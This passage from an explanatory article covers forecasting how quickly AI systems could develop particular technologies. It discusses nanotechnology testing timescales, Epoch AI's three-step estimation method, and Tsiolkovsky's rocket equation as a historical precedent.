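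Building the first parts could also be slow for mechanical reasons. If a single tip placed one atom a minute, a million-atom part would take almost two years. A thousand tips working in parallel would need about 17 hours, but someone would first have to make a thousand reliable tips.

Cotra's timescale allows few slow tests. If the final manufacturing stage took 6 months, a two-year project would have 18 months for testing, enough for four four-month rounds or 78 one-week rounds. Her prediction is therefore plausible only if AIs can learn nearly everything they need from a handful of experiments, or can quickly build laboratories that can complete a round in days. Designed proteins, which companies already make and test by the hundred, might be a faster first step than diamond-like parts. But proteins are soft and work mostly in water, so a team would still have to work out how to get from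 them to stiff machines.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, thinks that people have worked much harder on predicting how capable AI will become than on working out how difficult particular technologies are to develop. In July 2026 it proposed a three-step method for filling the gap:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State what the AI can do, for example how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
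3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI uses self-replicating space probes to illustrate the first step, defining the technology. It defines a probe as a machine that can land in a new star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. A definition this specific matters for time estimates. "Nanotechnology", for example, could mean a single gear or a factory that makes more factories, and the factory might need many times as many rounds of testing.

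The group considers economic growth a poor substitute for such estimates. Even a hundredfold rise in world output from AI would not show whether anyone could build nanotechnology. The group knows of only one public analysis of the kind it wants. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

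One objection is that the future is too uncertain for this to work. Epoch AI answers with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. He used an equation for the speed a rocket gains:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape Earth. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket would need a starting mass of about 13 tonnes for each tonne that escapes, ignoring losses to air and gravity. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is about 1 kilometre per second, it would need more than 70,000 tonnes. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which fuel to use without building anything.

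Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that including failures might make the record look worse. The rocket example is also limited as support for the third step, because Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that space travel was possible but not that rockets would take 41 years to get there, or how many engines would explode along the way. To estimate a time, a researcher also needs *n*, *t* and *q*, which the physics of the finished machine doesn't provide.

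Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI replies that researchers can start by modeling a billion AIs that only match top human experts. If those could develop nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, a smarter AI still might, but researchers would at least learn which abilities it would need. For nanotechnology, such a study could begin by estimating how many failed placements a team would have to examine before its error rate fell to one in a million, and how many it could examine in a week.
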